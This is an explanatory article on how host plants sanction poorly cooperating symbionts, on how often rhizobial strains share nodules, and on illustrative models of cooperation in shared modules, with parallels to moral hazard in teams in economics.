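# Mixed infections and the limits of host sanctions: when a host cannot tell which partner did the work

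## Why hosts punish poor partners, and at what scale

A mutualism is a relationship between two species from which both gain. Many mutualisms pair a large organism, the host, with many much smaller ones, the symbionts, which live on or in it. Helping the host usually leaves a symbiont with fewer resources for its own reproduction. A symbiont that takes what the host gives without helping should therefore outbreed its neighbours, and over enough generations the helpers should disappear. Part of the reason they have not seems to be that hosts cut supplies to the parts of their bodies where symbionts do little work, a response called a sanction. A host often feeds several symbionts through one organ, so how well a sanction protects cooperation depends on how precisely the host can target it.

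### Three partnerships

Legumes such as peas, beans and clover grow small swellings on their roots called nodules, which house soil bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they convert nitrogen gas, which plants cannot use, into ammonia, which they can. In return, the plant supplies them with carbon compounds from photosynthesis. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of bacteria in a pea nodule. Some swell into bacteroids, which do all the fixing but can never return to living freely in the soil. The rest stay undifferentiated, fix nothing, and presumably escape into the soil when the nodule ages and breaks down. In soybean, by contrast, bacteroids can still reproduce.

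Fixing nitrogen takes a great deal of energy that a bacterium could otherwise put into its own growth. But a single cell that gets into a nodule can leave many millions of descendants there within a few weeks, according to Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*.

Fig trees give wasps a nursery and food for their larvae, and the wasps provide the trees' only pollination. A fig is a hollow flower head lined on the inside with hundreds of tiny flowers. One or more female wasps, called foundresses, crawl in to pollinate the flowers and lay eggs in them. Each flower then produces either a seed or a wasp. How much effort pollination takes depends on the wasp species. *Extremely high proportions of male flowers and geographic variation in floral ratios* explains that about a third of fig species have passive pollinators, which get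 dusted with pollen as they leave the fig where they were born. An active pollinator seeks out the pollen, packs it into pockets on her thorax, and later uses her forelegs to take it out and place it on the flowers of another fig.

That work takes time and energy, but it is less certain how much a wasp would gain by skipping it. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, note that foundresses spend all their time inside the fig laying eggs and pollinating, and that they rarely run out of eggs, so a wasp that skipped pollination might lay more. They also found a small number of wasps in Panama that naturally carry no pollen, but said it was unclear whether those wasps benefit.

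The third partnership, the most common, is with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in most land plants and grow as fine threads through the soil and into the root. The fungus brings in mineral nutrients, mainly phosphorus, and the plant supplies carbon. They exchange these across arbuscules, tiny tree-shaped branches that the fungus forms inside single root cells. The fungus has to grow the threads that forage, and it cannot use the phosphorus it hands over. The root has no separate chamber for each partner, such as a nodule or a fig, so threads of different fungi can run side by side through the same stretch of tissue.

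### Why helping is hard to sustain

None of the hosts in these partnerships inherits its symbionts. A young legume, for example, picks up rhizobia from the soil. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons to expect non-fixing strains to do well. The first is that rhizobia acquired this way move on to unrelated plants, so they don't benefit in the long term from the health of their current host. The second is that a plant usually carries several strains at once.

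The second point creates a commons problem. Only the strain that fixes nitrogen gives up resources to do so. The nitrogen makes the plant grow and photosynthesise more, and the extra carbon can reach every nodule on the root, including those of strains that fixed nothing. Oono, Denison and Kiers (2009), in *Controlling the reproductive fate of rhizobia*, describe how strains sharing a plant benefit together from fixation, yet each might raise its own reproduction relative to the others by fixing less. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* makes the same point about hosts and symbionts in general, that a symbiont's sacrifice for its host also helps its competitors, the other symbionts in that host.

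Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive to stop fixing nitrogen is. Suppose ten strains hold equal shares of one root system. Each strain that fixes nitrogen gives up 1 unit of growth, and for each one that does, the healthier plant returns 5 units, split evenly among all ten. If every strain fixes nitrogen, each receives 5 units and nets 4. If one strain stops, the other nine still bring in 45 units, so the idle strain receives 4.5 and gives up nothing, while each of the nine nets 3.5. A strain does better by stopping whatever the others do, because its own work returns only half a unit to it for each unit it gives up, but if all ten stop, they all end with zero.

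The result reverses if the plant sends each return only to the nodules whose nitrogen produced it. A strain that fixes nitrogen then nets 4, and a strain that does not gets nothing. Sanctions are attractive as an explanation because they turn a shared benefit back into a private one, without requiring the symbionts to be related or to stay with one host for generations.

Chen and colleagues point out that a legume typically has one generation a year, while a bacterium can divide every few hours. Mutations that disable nitrogen fixation therefore have many chances to arise and spread before the plant can evolve a response.

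### Why legumes do not simply keep poor strains out

It is difficult for the plant to admit only good partners because the bacteria can fix nitrogen only after a nodule has begun to form. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (Underwood and Poole, 2026) describes the steps in peas. The root releases flavonoids, and compatible rhizobia respond with signal molecules called Nod factors. The root hair curls and traps the bacteria, and a nodule begins to form. The bacteria then enter the plant's cells and turn into bacteroids that can fix nitrogen. The plant can therefore use the early signals to recognize a compatible kind of bacterium, but not to tell how much nitrogen it will fix weeks later.

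When researchers compared a normal strain with a near-isogenic mutant, one genetically alike except that it could not fix nitrogen, the mutant competed for entry about as well as its parent, according to *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains*. Legumes do prefer some compatible strains to others at this stage, which the literature calls partner selection or partner choice. Sanctions come later, after the nodule forms, and respond to what happens inside it.

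### Denison's proposal

In *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia* (2000), the agronomist R. Ford Denison worked out how such a response might shape bacterial evolution. He started from the premise that legumes cannot reliably recognise parasitic strains, and argued that sanctions after infection could keep those strains in check. He considered sanctions at two scales, against individual bacteroids (for instance, with digestive enzymes) and against whole nodules (for instance, by making them less permeable to oxygen).

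Which scale of punishment matters for evolution depends on which bacteria leave descendants. In soybean and other legumes whose nodules stop growing at a fixed size, bacteroids usually can reproduce, so killing or starving one that fixes little nitrogen removes its genes from the next generation. In pea and other legumes whose nodules keep growing at the tip, bacteroids generally cannot reproduce, so punishing one does not change the soil population. Denison argued that sanctioning the whole nodule could still work in these plants through kin selection, because the sanction also harms the undifferentiated bacteria that will escape into the soil, which are close relatives of the bacteroids and normally members of the same clone.

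The argument assumes that the bacteria a host punishes are relatives of the ones that failed to fix nitrogen. This need not be true when two strains share a nodule. Denison wrote that mixed nodules could weaken whole-nodule sanctions and that nobody knew how common such nodules were in the field.

### The soybean experiment

In 2003 Toby Kiers, Denison and two colleagues tested the idea directly. They used a single normal strain of soybean rhizobia, because two strains might differ in ways other than how much nitrogen they fix. To force the bacteria to cheat, they replaced the nitrogen in the air with argon, an inert gas, and kept the oxygen level the same. They estimated that this cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of the normal rate.

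The researchers used an argon mixture to stop rhizobia from fixing nitrogen, and tested the effect at three scales. At the largest, they compared plants whose entire root systems were in the argon mixture with other plants in ordinary air. They also divided the roots of single plants between two chambers and gave argon to one half. At the smallest scale, they enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant in separate chambers, one with air and one with argon, for ten days. At every scale, the rhizobia that could fix nitrogen reached larger numbers, and those prevented from fixing it lost roughly half their reproductive success.

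The smaller-scale comparisons provide the stronger evidence. If a whole plant lacks nitrogen, its bacteria might do badly just because the plant is sick. Two nodules on one root share the same plant, so a difference between them suggests a cause that acts on individual nodules. The team also had to rule out a nitrogen shortage in the bacteria kept in argon, and calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days. Within 48 hours the argon nodules had become less permeable to oxygen and had less oxygen inside. A cut in sugar supply would have raised the oxygen level, because bacteria that burn less sugar use less oxygen. Reduced oxygen supply therefore seemed the likely means of punishment in soybean, though work on other legumes has since found reduced carbon supply and, in the *Medicago* plants that Chen and colleagues studied, defence reactions as well.

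*Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction*, however, reports a trial that gave soybeans a fixing strain and a non-fixing mutant together and found no evidence of sanctions in the viability of the bacteria in the nodules. Timing may account for some of the disagreement between studies. In an earlier pea study that Underwood and colleagues describe, poor nodules were already smaller at 28 days but held about as many viable bacteria as good ones, and the count collapsed only by day 56. A count taken too early could therefore miss a real sanction. The pea study doesn't show that this happened in the soybean trial, and the two species may respond differently.

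### Output is enough

The good and bad nodules in the argon experiment held the same strain, so the plant cannot have told them apart by any mark on the bacteria. It responded to nitrogen, or to something that follows from nitrogen, which means a host can sanction a cheat without identifying it.

The host's response is also graded. Kiers (2006) held soybean rhizobia at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100% of their potential fixation and found that their fitness rose with the amount they fixed. In peas, the response also depends on the other nodules on the plant. Underwood and Poole report that a mediocre strain keeps its supply when the others are worse and loses part of it when they are better. They also split pea roots between two pots, with a good strain in one and a mediocre strain in the other. The mediocre strain's nodules were still much smaller, as they were when both strains grew in both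 pots, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system. A plant that sends more carbon to wherever nitrogen is coming from would produce this pattern without anything like judgement. Jandér and colleagues treat the harm to poor symbionts as a by-product of such selective feeding. "Sanction" here means any host response that lowers the fitness of a symbiont that provides little benefit, however the response evolved.

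A host that responds to output can single out one symbiont only if it can detect that symbiont's contribution separately and cut off its supply separately. An oxygen barrier around a nodule, for example, acts on everything inside, and a tree that drops an unpollinated fig kills every larva in it.

### One occupant, then two

In this literature, a module is a separate host structure in which symbionts live and receive their reward, such as one nodule, fig or flower. A module-level sanction affects all the occupants of a module according to their joint output, while an individual-level sanction affects one occupant and spares the others. In a nodule, an individual-level sanction would act on single plant cells according to the bacteria each one houses, which researchers call a cell-autonomous sanction.

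When each module has only one occupant, the distinction has no practical effect. The module's output is the occupant's output, so even a coarse response that cuts off the whole module punishes the right symbiont. In the soybean experiment, every nodule held a single strain, so the experiment could establish that sanctions exist but not whether they act within a nodule.

When a module holds one occupant that works and one that does not, an individual-level sanction still targets the idle one, but a module-level sanction can only respond to their combined output. If that output is good enough, the host keeps up the supply and the idle occupant benefits from the other's work. If it is not, the host cuts the supply to both, including the one that works. A graded response would reduce the supply to both, so the idle occupant would still gain something from the other's work and the working one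 would still lose some of its supply.

Jandér and colleagues mention an example of the coarse response from coral reefs. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but sometimes bite the client instead. They often work in pairs. A client bitten by one of the pair could chase the culprit, but the client swims away instead, and both cleaners lose their meal. The more precise punishment comes from the male cleaner, who often chases the female if she has cheated. Rhizobia are not known to punish each other this way, so in plants the precision has to come from the host.

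Jandér and colleagues later measured that precision in a Panamanian fig, and others have tried to measure it in nodules and in mycorrhizal roots, where it is not obvious what the module would be. The question for each host is whether its sanctions can distinguish between two partners that share a module and, if they cannot, how much protection a poor partner gains by sharing one with a good partner. For legumes, the answer matters only to the extent that strains share nodules.

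## How two bacterial strains come to share a nodule, and how often

In most legumes, rhizobia enter the root through a root hair, a thin outgrowth of a single surface cell. The passage is so narrow that a nodule usually fills with the descendants of one bacterium, even when many strains live in the surrounding soil. Two strains sometimes get through together, and estimates of how often this happens range from about 2% to 100% of nodules.

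### From the root hair to the nodule

Only young, emerging root hairs can take up rhizobia, and any one stretch of root can be infected for only a few hours, according to *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains*. A hair that curls around attached bacteria traps them between two layers of its own wall, where they multiply into a small colony.

Gage (2004), in *Infection and Invasion of Roots by Symbiotic, Nitrogen-Fixing Rhizobia during Nodulation*, describes the next steps in plants such as alfalfa and pea. A narrow tube called an infection thread grows from the curl down the inside of the hair, and the bacteria keep it full by dividing. At the far end of the cell, the thread fuses with the cell wall. The wall of the neighbouring cell then breaks down and a new thread starts at that spot, as *Structure and Development of the Legume-Rhizobial Symbiotic Interface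 in Infection Threads* explains. The thread branches when it reaches the young nodule, which gives the bacteria more places to leave it. Plant cells then take in the bacteria and surround them with a membrane.

Two strains can end up in one nodule if a single curled root hair traps both, or if infection threads from two different root hairs grow into the same nodule. The curl is the first bottleneck. *The rhizobial effector NopT targets Nod factor receptors to regulate symbiosis* describes infection in *Lotus japonicus*, a small legume common in laboratories, as starting when the tip of a root hair curls around a single bacterium. If every infection started this way, no thread would carry two strains.

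In *Analysis of Infection Thread Development Using Gfp- and DsRed-Expressing Sinorhizobium meliloti*, Gage (2002) gave alfalfa a mixture of bacteria that glowed either red or green, so that he could follow both under a microscope. Most infection threads contained only one colour. Some contained both, but these led to mixed nodules less often than he expected.

He attributed this to a second bottleneck, which occurs inside the thread. In most mixed threads the two colours lie in alternating bands with sharp edges, and each band seems to descend from one bacterium that entered very early. Only the bacteria near the tip grow. Those further back stay where they are, so as the thread lengthens, the strain at the very front leaves the other behind.

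In one version of Gage's model, bacteria grow only within 60 micrometres of the thread's tip, where they double every four hours. A strain that holds the front 20 micrometres would fill this growth zone in a little over six hours, and every growing bacterium in the thread would then belong to it. Even a single bacterium 2 micrometres long would fill the zone in about 20 hours if it started at the tip. The model also predicts longer bands towards the tip, because the bacteria there keep growing for longer, and mixed threads commonly show this pattern.

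In some threads, however, the two strains look randomly mixed, without clear bands. The model also describes only a single thread, so it does not rule out two threads bringing different strains into one nodule.

### A test with strains that differ in one gene

A non-fixing strain can share a nodule only if the plant lets it in. The plant should admit it, because at entry it cannot yet tell how much nitrogen the strain will fix. Several studies had reported that legumes favour good nitrogen fixers at entry, but they compared strains that differed in many ways. A strain might occupy more nodules because it swims better or makes an antibiotic, not because the plant prefers it. Annet Westhoek and colleagues addressed this problem in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* by comparing two versions of one pea strain that differed only in *nifH*, a gene the bacterium needs to fix nitrogen. They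 disrupted the gene in one version and confirmed that plants carrying that version fixed no measurable nitrogen.

The team also gave the two versions different marker genes, so that a stain turned one magenta and the other blue. They swapped the markers for half the inoculated plants, in case the markers affected the result. They mixed fixing and non-fixing bacteria in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1 and added about 10,000 cells to each pot. Three weeks later they counted an average of 183 nodules per plant.

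The non-fixing strain entered pea roots as readily as its fixing parent. The parent's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.02), where a slope of 1 would mean no selection.

Once the nodules had formed, the fixing ones covered an average of 1.20 square millimetres in photographs, more than twice the area of non-fixing nodules on the same plants. Plants given the mixture richest in the fixing strain also formed about 30% fewer nodules than plants given the poorest mixture, probably because a root stops starting new nodules once it has enough working ones.

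The smaller nodules suggest that the plant gave fewer resources to the bacteria inside them. Westhoek and colleagues were more cautious about whether those bacteria also left fewer descendants, because they measured nodule area and did not count living cells.

### What the diffusion model predicts

Nodules with both colours made up 2.02% of the total on average. Most contained one patch of each strain, though a few looked like the result of several separate infections. To explain how the frequency varied, the team used a simple diffusion model:

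*F* = *pqε*

*F* is the frequency of mixed nodules, *p* is the fixing strain's share of the bacteria around the root, *q* is the non-fixing strain's share, and *ε* is the chance that two bacteria enter a nodule together. The model assumes that the two strains are well mixed in the soil. Nobody knew *ε* beforehand, so the model could not predict how common mixed nodules would be, only how their frequency should change with the proportions of the two strains.

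The model predicts the most mixed nodules when the two strains are equally common. In a 1:1 mixture, *pq* is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. In a 1:10 mixture it is about 0.083, so mixed nodules should be about three times as common in the 1:1 mixture. The team found that the odds of a mixed nodule were 3.5 times as high in the 1:1 mixture as in the 1:10 mixture, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.9.

The model also implies that crowding should produce more mixed nodules, because two bacteria are then more likely to be near the same hair at once. In a second experiment, the researchers used equal mixtures and varied the dose from 100 cells per pot to 100 million. Each tenfold increase added almost two percentage points to the frequency of mixed nodules. The frequency rose as predicted, but the model does not predict how steep the rise should be.

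The 2.02% figure leaves out nodules that two bacteria of the same strain entered together, because these show only one colour. A small correction to the formula gives a rough estimate that includes them. If two bacteria enter a nodule at random, the chance that they differ in strain is 2*pq*, since either strain can come first. (The factor of two does not affect the team's test, which used only proportions.) Averaged over the three mixtures, 2*pq* is about 0.28, so a mixed frequency of 2.02% would mean that two bacteria entered about 7% of all nodules.

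The overall frequency of mixed nodules also understates how often a rare strain shares a nodule. If two bacteria enter 7% of nodules in the mixture with one non-fixing cell for every ten fixing cells, only about 1.2% of all nodules would be mixed. But the non-fixing strain would be present in only about a tenth of the nodules, and roughly one in eight of those would also contain the fixing strain. The fixing strain would share little more than 1% of its nodules.

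### Why the published figures differ

According to Westhoek and colleagues, earlier estimates of the frequency of mixed nodules ranged from 2 to 74%. In a later study, *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* (2016), Checcucci, Azzarello and colleagues gave alfalfa seedlings pairs of strains and found both strains in 27 to 100% of the nodules. They argued against the usual view that each nodule holds one strain.

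In *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* (2007), Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues took several bacterial isolates from each nodule of annual lupines growing in the field and compared their DNA fingerprints. They described mixed nodules as common but gave no percentage.

| Study and plant | Setting | Bacteria added | How the team told strains apart | Mixed nodules |
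|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, pea | Pots of sand and vermiculite | 10,000 per pot in the main experiment | Colour stain | 2.02% |
| Checcucci and colleagues, alfalfa | Agar plates | 10 million, spread directly over the seedling root | Colonies and DNA from crushed nodules | 27–100% |
| Denison and colleagues, annual lupines | Field | None reported | DNA fingerprints of several isolates per nodule | "Common" |

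The difference in dose explains part of the gap between pea and alfalfa. The alfalfa seedlings received about a thousand times as many bacteria as the peas in the main experiment, applied directly to the root. But in the pea density experiment, a thousandfold increase added less than six percentage points. Unless alfalfa responds much more strongly to bacterial density than pea does, the higher dose cannot explain most of the gap.

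The alfalfa method could also detect much smaller minorities. The pea study counted a nodule as mixed only if it had a visible patch of each colour, and the smallest fixing-strain patch the team measured covered 1.1% of the area. Checcucci and colleagues crushed each nodule, grew colonies from it and searched for DNA sequences specific to each strain. Their counts ran from about ten bacteria per nodule to about a million, so a nodule can count as mixed when it holds a handful of cells from one strain and a very large number from the other. The non-fixing strain was usually less numerous, though it outnumbered its partner in some nodules.

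The DNA counts were mostly ten to a hundred times higher than the colony counts, possibly because alfalfa bacteroids carry several copies of their genome but cannot grow into colonies. Colony counts therefore better indicate which bacteria could return to the soil and reproduce. DNA tests can also detect dead cells, including any left on the outside of a nodule after the bleach wash. The team plated the final rinse water to check for leftover cells, but plating detects only living bacteria.

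These figures are still hard to reconcile with Gage's two-colour experiment, which used the same plant and bacterial species. In the later study, heavy inoculation might have sent several infection threads into each nodule, allowing strains to share it despite the bottleneck within each thread, but Checcucci and colleagues did not trace how the strains entered.

Studies that identify colonies one at a time have the opposite problem, because they can miss the rarer strain. If a researcher tests one colony per nodule, no nodule will appear mixed. If the rarer strain makes up 10% of the colonies that grow from a nodule, a sample of five colonies will miss it 59% of the time, and a sample of twenty will miss it 12% of the time. If it makes up only 1%, even a sample of twenty will miss it about four times out of five. A survey like the lupine one therefore probably found fewer mixed nodules than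 there were, unless contamination inflated its count.

### From pots to soil

Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate mixing, because researchers usually stir the strains into one liquid before pouring it into a pot or spreading it on a root. In ordinary moist soil, rhizobia hardly move, and roots mostly grow into bacteria that are already there, according to *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains*. Swimming probably matters only for short periods after rain or watering, when water fills the pores between soil particles.

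A bacterium that stays where it divided will often have its own clones as neighbours. Two bacteria that enter a root hair together in undisturbed soil may therefore be the same strain more often than the diffusion model assumes. A new non-fixing mutant would at first be surrounded by its own descendants, making it less likely to share a nodule with a fixing strain. This effect should be weaker in wet soil, and neighbours are more likely to be different strains where many strains live close together.

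To approximate natural conditions, Checcucci and colleagues used unsterilised garden soil and added about 20,000 rhizobia per gram, which they considered similar to the density in farmland. They again found mixed nodules, which shows that strains can share nodules in soil as well as on agar, but they had added both strains themselves. The lupine survey is better evidence about natural soil because it sampled plants in the field, and it suggests that limited movement does not keep strains apart.

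### Strains that cannot start a nodule

Some bacteria found in nodules seem unable to start one. In *Dynamic genomic architecture of mutualistic cooperation in a wild population of Mesorhizobium*, Porter, Faber-Hammond and colleagues (2018) examined 38 closely related strains from the nodules of a wild Californian legume, *Acmispon wrangelianus*. Six (16%) lacked the symbiosis island, a block of roughly 500,000 DNA letters that carries most of the genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen.

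The researchers then gave plants one strain at a time. Strains without the island generally formed no nodules, and the plants that received them grew no better than plants with no rhizobia. One of these strains produced a few nodules, but the team suspected that a few bacteria with the island had contaminated the culture.

Since all six strains came from nodules, Porter and colleagues proposed that the strains had entered nodules that others had started. The strains may instead have lost the island after infecting the plant. When the team grew eight strains that carried the island in liquid culture for a month, none lost it, though losses might be more frequent inside plant tissue. In *Acmispon strigosus*, a close relative of the host plant, strains that cannot form nodules commonly infect nodules alongside strains that can, which favours shared entry. Bacteria from other genera, without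 nitrogen-fixation genes, can also enter root hairs along with infecting rhizobia, which Westhoek and colleagues call "piggybacking".

A non-fixing strain that keeps its nodulation genes can start nodules of its own, where the plant can punish it without harming other strains. A strain without those genes can enter a nodule only when another strain starts it, so every nodule it occupies begins as a mixed one. It also cannot replace the strains it depends on because, as Porter and colleagues point out, the strains that can start nodules become rarer as it becomes more common, which leaves fewer nodules for it to enter.

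## How sharing dilutes the reward for cooperating

When a host responds only to a module's joint output, each occupant gets only part of the benefit of its own work, and that part shrinks as the number of occupants increases. With enough occupants, each does better by cheating than by cooperating, and simple arithmetic gives the number at which this happens.

### A model with invented numbers

The model is an illustration and describes no particular host. Suppose *n* unrelated bacteria found a nodule together. Founder *i* either cooperates by fixing nitrogen (*x*ᵢ = 1) or cheats by fixing none (*x*ᵢ = 0). The host cannot detect these separate contributions. It responds to their average, *X*, and supplies the nodule with

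*R*(*X*) = 1 + *X*

A nodule full of cheats therefore receives 1 unit and a nodule full of cooperators receives 2. The founders divide the supply equally, and a cooperator spends a fifth of its share on fixing nitrogen. What remains goes into reproduction, so the fitness of founder *i* is

*w*ᵢ = *R*(*X*)(1 − 0.2*x*ᵢ)/*n*

The reward is modeled as rising smoothly with *X* because Kiers found a graded response in soybean. The figures below leave out the final division by *n*, which is the same for every founder in modules of a given size.

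A founder that switches from cheating to cooperating raises *X*, and therefore the reward, by 1/*n*, but gives up a fifth of the new reward. It benefits from switching if the increase is larger than the amount it gives up.

| Founders in the module | The other founders | Fitness if it cooperates | Fitness if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | One cooperator | 1.60 | 1.50 |
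| 2 | One cheat | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Two cooperators | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 3 | One of each | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | Two cheats | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Four cooperators | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 5 | Four cheats | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With two founders, cooperating adds 0.5 to a founder's reward and takes away at most 0.4, so a founder does better by cooperating whichever kind of partner it has. Comparing the partners within a mixed module can hide this, because the cheat gets 1.50 and the cooperator 1.20, but the cheat would have got 1.60 by cooperating. If half of all founders cooperate and they pair at random, cooperators average 1.40 and cheats 1.25, so cooperation spreads.

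With three founders, cooperating raises the reward by only 0.33, and a cooperator loses a fifth of its reward. If the other two founders cooperate, that fifth is 0.40, so a cheat would do better. If the other two are cheats, the reward is smaller and a fifth of it is only 0.27, so a cooperator comes out ahead. Each type therefore does better when it is rare. If founders mix at random, the population settles at half cooperators and half cheats, because a founder is then equally likely to meet two cooperators or two cheats, and the advantage of cheating in the first case cancels the advantage of cooperating in the second.

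With four founders, cooperating is at best as good as cheating, and only when the other three all cheat. With five, a founder that cooperates gains 0.20 in reward but loses at least 0.24, so cheating is better whatever the others do. Yet each founder gets 1.60 if all five cooperate and only 1.00 if all five cheat. Sharing a nodule therefore recreates, on a smaller scale, the commons problem that sanctions were supposed to remove.

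The number of founders at which cooperation fails depends on the invented cost and on how steeply the reward rises. If fixing nitrogen took 5% of a founder's share, the cost could never exceed 0.1, and cooperation would win in any module with fewer than ten founders. With a reward of 1 + 3*X*, three cooperators would get 3.20 each and a cheat alongside two cooperators would get 3.00, so cooperation would win in the three-founder module. Real sanctions do vary in strength. Kiers found that adding nitrate to the soil made them more severe.

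Even the steepest version of this graded rule has a limit. It would make the reward proportional to the contribution, so a module of cheats would receive nothing. Five cooperators would then get 0.80 each, and a lone cheat among four cooperators would also get 0.80. With six or more founders, a lone cheat would do better than if it cooperated. As long as fixing nitrogen takes up a fifth of a founder's share, no reward that rises in a straight line can remove a lone cheat's advantage in a large module of cooperators.

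Most pea nodules seem to have a single founder, so few come near these numbers. With the fitness losses assumed here, so little sharing would not make cheating worthwhile. It might be worthwhile in crowded alfalfa nodules or in a fig with several foundresses.

### When the founders are relatives

The calculation so far assumes that whether one founder cooperates is independent of whether the others do. If the founders are clones, they carry the same genes and either all cooperate or all cheat. Five clones get 1.60 each if they fix nitrogen and 1.00 each if they don't. A mutation that disables nitrogen fixation then changes the contribution of the whole module, as it would if a single bacterium had founded it.

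Most cases should fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the chance that any other founder is a clone of the one in question, and suppose that a founder that is not a clone is a random member of the population. Being a cooperator rather than a cheat then goes along with an average difference in *X* of

*s* = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

Without relatives, *s* is 1/*n*, as before. If all the founders are clones, it is 1.

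With five founders and an *r* of one half, a rare cheat in a population of almost all cooperators shares its module with an average of two other copies of itself. The module then holds three cheats and two cooperators, so *X* is 0.4 and the cheat's fitness is 1.40, compared with 1.80 if it had no relatives there. The surrounding cooperators have a fitness of 1.60, so the cheat declines. A rare cooperator in a population of cheats benefits from sharing its module with copies of itself, and its fitness averages 1.28, compared with 1.00 for the cheats.

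In this model, cooperation can resist a rare cheat when *s* is above 0.4 and can spread when rare if *s* is above 0.25. Between those values, cooperators and cheats coexist. With five founders, the corresponding values of *r* are 0.25 and 0.0625. In very large modules, *s* is close to *r*, so cooperation resists cheats only if *r* is above about 0.4.

Relatedness can offset this dilution even if the bacteria do not recognise their relatives. Copies of the same gene only need to tend to end up in the same module, which is plausible where rhizobia hardly move through the soil. But the relatives have to share the module whose supply depends on the nitrogen they fix. West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, used a series of models to argue against the idea that rhizobia fix nitrogen because it feeds their relatives in the soil nearby.

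### Punishing any module that contains a cheat

A host might instead respond with a cut-off. For example, it might supply 2 units to a module in which every founder cooperates and 1 unit to any other module, however many cooperators it contains.

In a five-founder module, this removes the temptation to cheat when the other four founders cooperate. A lone cheat now earns 1.00 instead of the 1.80 it would have earned under the graded rule, while a founder that cooperates with the other four still earns 1.60. Each founder's choice decides what happens to the whole module, so the module's size no longer dilutes the effect of that choice.

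But the four cooperators that share a module with that cheat also lose, receiving 0.80 each under the cut-off instead of the 1.44 they would have received under the graded rule. That is less than the cheat receives, because the cooperators still use resources to fix nitrogen.

This makes it hard for cooperation to get started. A rare cooperator whose partners are random members of the population almost always shares a module with at least one cheat. It earns 0.80 when cheats earn 1.00, and it disappears. If *p* is the proportion of cooperators in the population, a cooperator's average fitness is

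0.8(1 + *p*ⁿ⁻¹)

because *p*ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all its partners cooperate. Cheats always earn 1.00. Cooperators therefore increase only if they already make up more than 25% of the population when modules have two founders, 50% when they have three, 71% when they have five and 86% when they have ten.

In two-founder modules, the harsher cut-off rule is worse for cooperation than the graded rule. Cooperators spread from any starting frequency under the graded rule, but under the cut-off they die out unless they start as more than a quarter of the population.

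Relatives help here too, but many more are needed. A rare cooperator gains only if every other founder in its module is its clone. With five founders, and each of the other four independently a clone with probability *r*, cooperation can spread from rarity only if *r* is above 0.71, compared with 1/16 under the graded rule.

### The same problem in economics

Economists study a human version of this problem, in which people work together and an employer can measure only their combined output. The standard treatment is Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). "Moral hazard" means the temptation to do less work when nobody can see how much each person does.

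Suppose five people run a workshop and divide the income equally. Each unit of effort brings in one dollar, but effort gets more tiring as a person does more of it, so an effort of *a* feels like losing *a*²/2 dollars. The group does best if each person puts in one unit. They then earn 5 dollars, and subtracting 2.50 dollars for the effort leaves a net gain of 2.50 dollars. But each person keeps only 20 cents of every dollar they bring in, so each stops at a fifth of a unit. The workshop then earns 1 dollar, and subtracting 10 cents for the effort leaves a net gain of only 90 cents.

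Holmström showed that no way of dividing the income can fix this if the group must always pay out exactly what it earns, a condition called budget balance. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof step by step. At the best level of effort, it takes each person about a cent's worth of effort to produce their last cent of output. Suppose income comes in a cent short. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter all five people, the rule has to take at least a cent from each, or five cents in total. But a group that pays out everything it earns can cut its total pay by only the one cent it lost. The proof also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of income, which a shorter proof by calculus would not.

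The result changes if the group can give up some of its income. Suppose each person receives 90 cents when the workshop earns at least 5 dollars and nothing when it earns less. If four people put in a full unit of effort, the fifth would save at most 50 cents of effort by slacking but lose 90 cents of pay, so the fifth puts in a full unit too. The workshop then pays out 4.50 of its 5 dollars.

The five could not easily hold each other to this, because after a bad month they would all prefer to share whatever had come in, so an outsider has to take the money. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), this is a reason for firms to have outside owners. A host plant is in a similar position to the outsider. It does not have to return the full value of a nodule's nitrogen to that nodule, and it can send the sugar it withholds elsewhere in the plant.

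Like the host's cut-off, the group penalty can sustain idleness as well as hard work. Once everyone works hard, each person does best to keep doing so. But if all five people expect the others to do nothing, each does best to do nothing too, because reaching the target alone would take five units and cost 12.50 dollars.

Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), in *Monitoring Teams*, study what an employer must do to rule out the idle outcome. Their employer divides workers into teams, each of which produces one joint signal of performance, much as each module gives a host one joint output. She always uses all her monitoring capacity when work must be the only possible outcome, but not always when it need only be one of the possible outcomes. The best teams are equal in size and mix workers who find effort hard with workers who find it easy. This is almost the opposite of the biological result, in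 which cooperation does best when partners share with others like themselves. The employer can adjust each worker's reward to how hard that worker finds the effort, but a host that sees only a nodule's joint output cannot.

Later work also found limits to Holmström's results. The workshop example assumes that people do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that when they do, the penalty does not always produce the best level of effort. He also described a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one person when output is low. The person spared can receive what the others lose, so the group still pays out all it earns. This contract can achieve the best level of effort in more situations than any other contract that does so.

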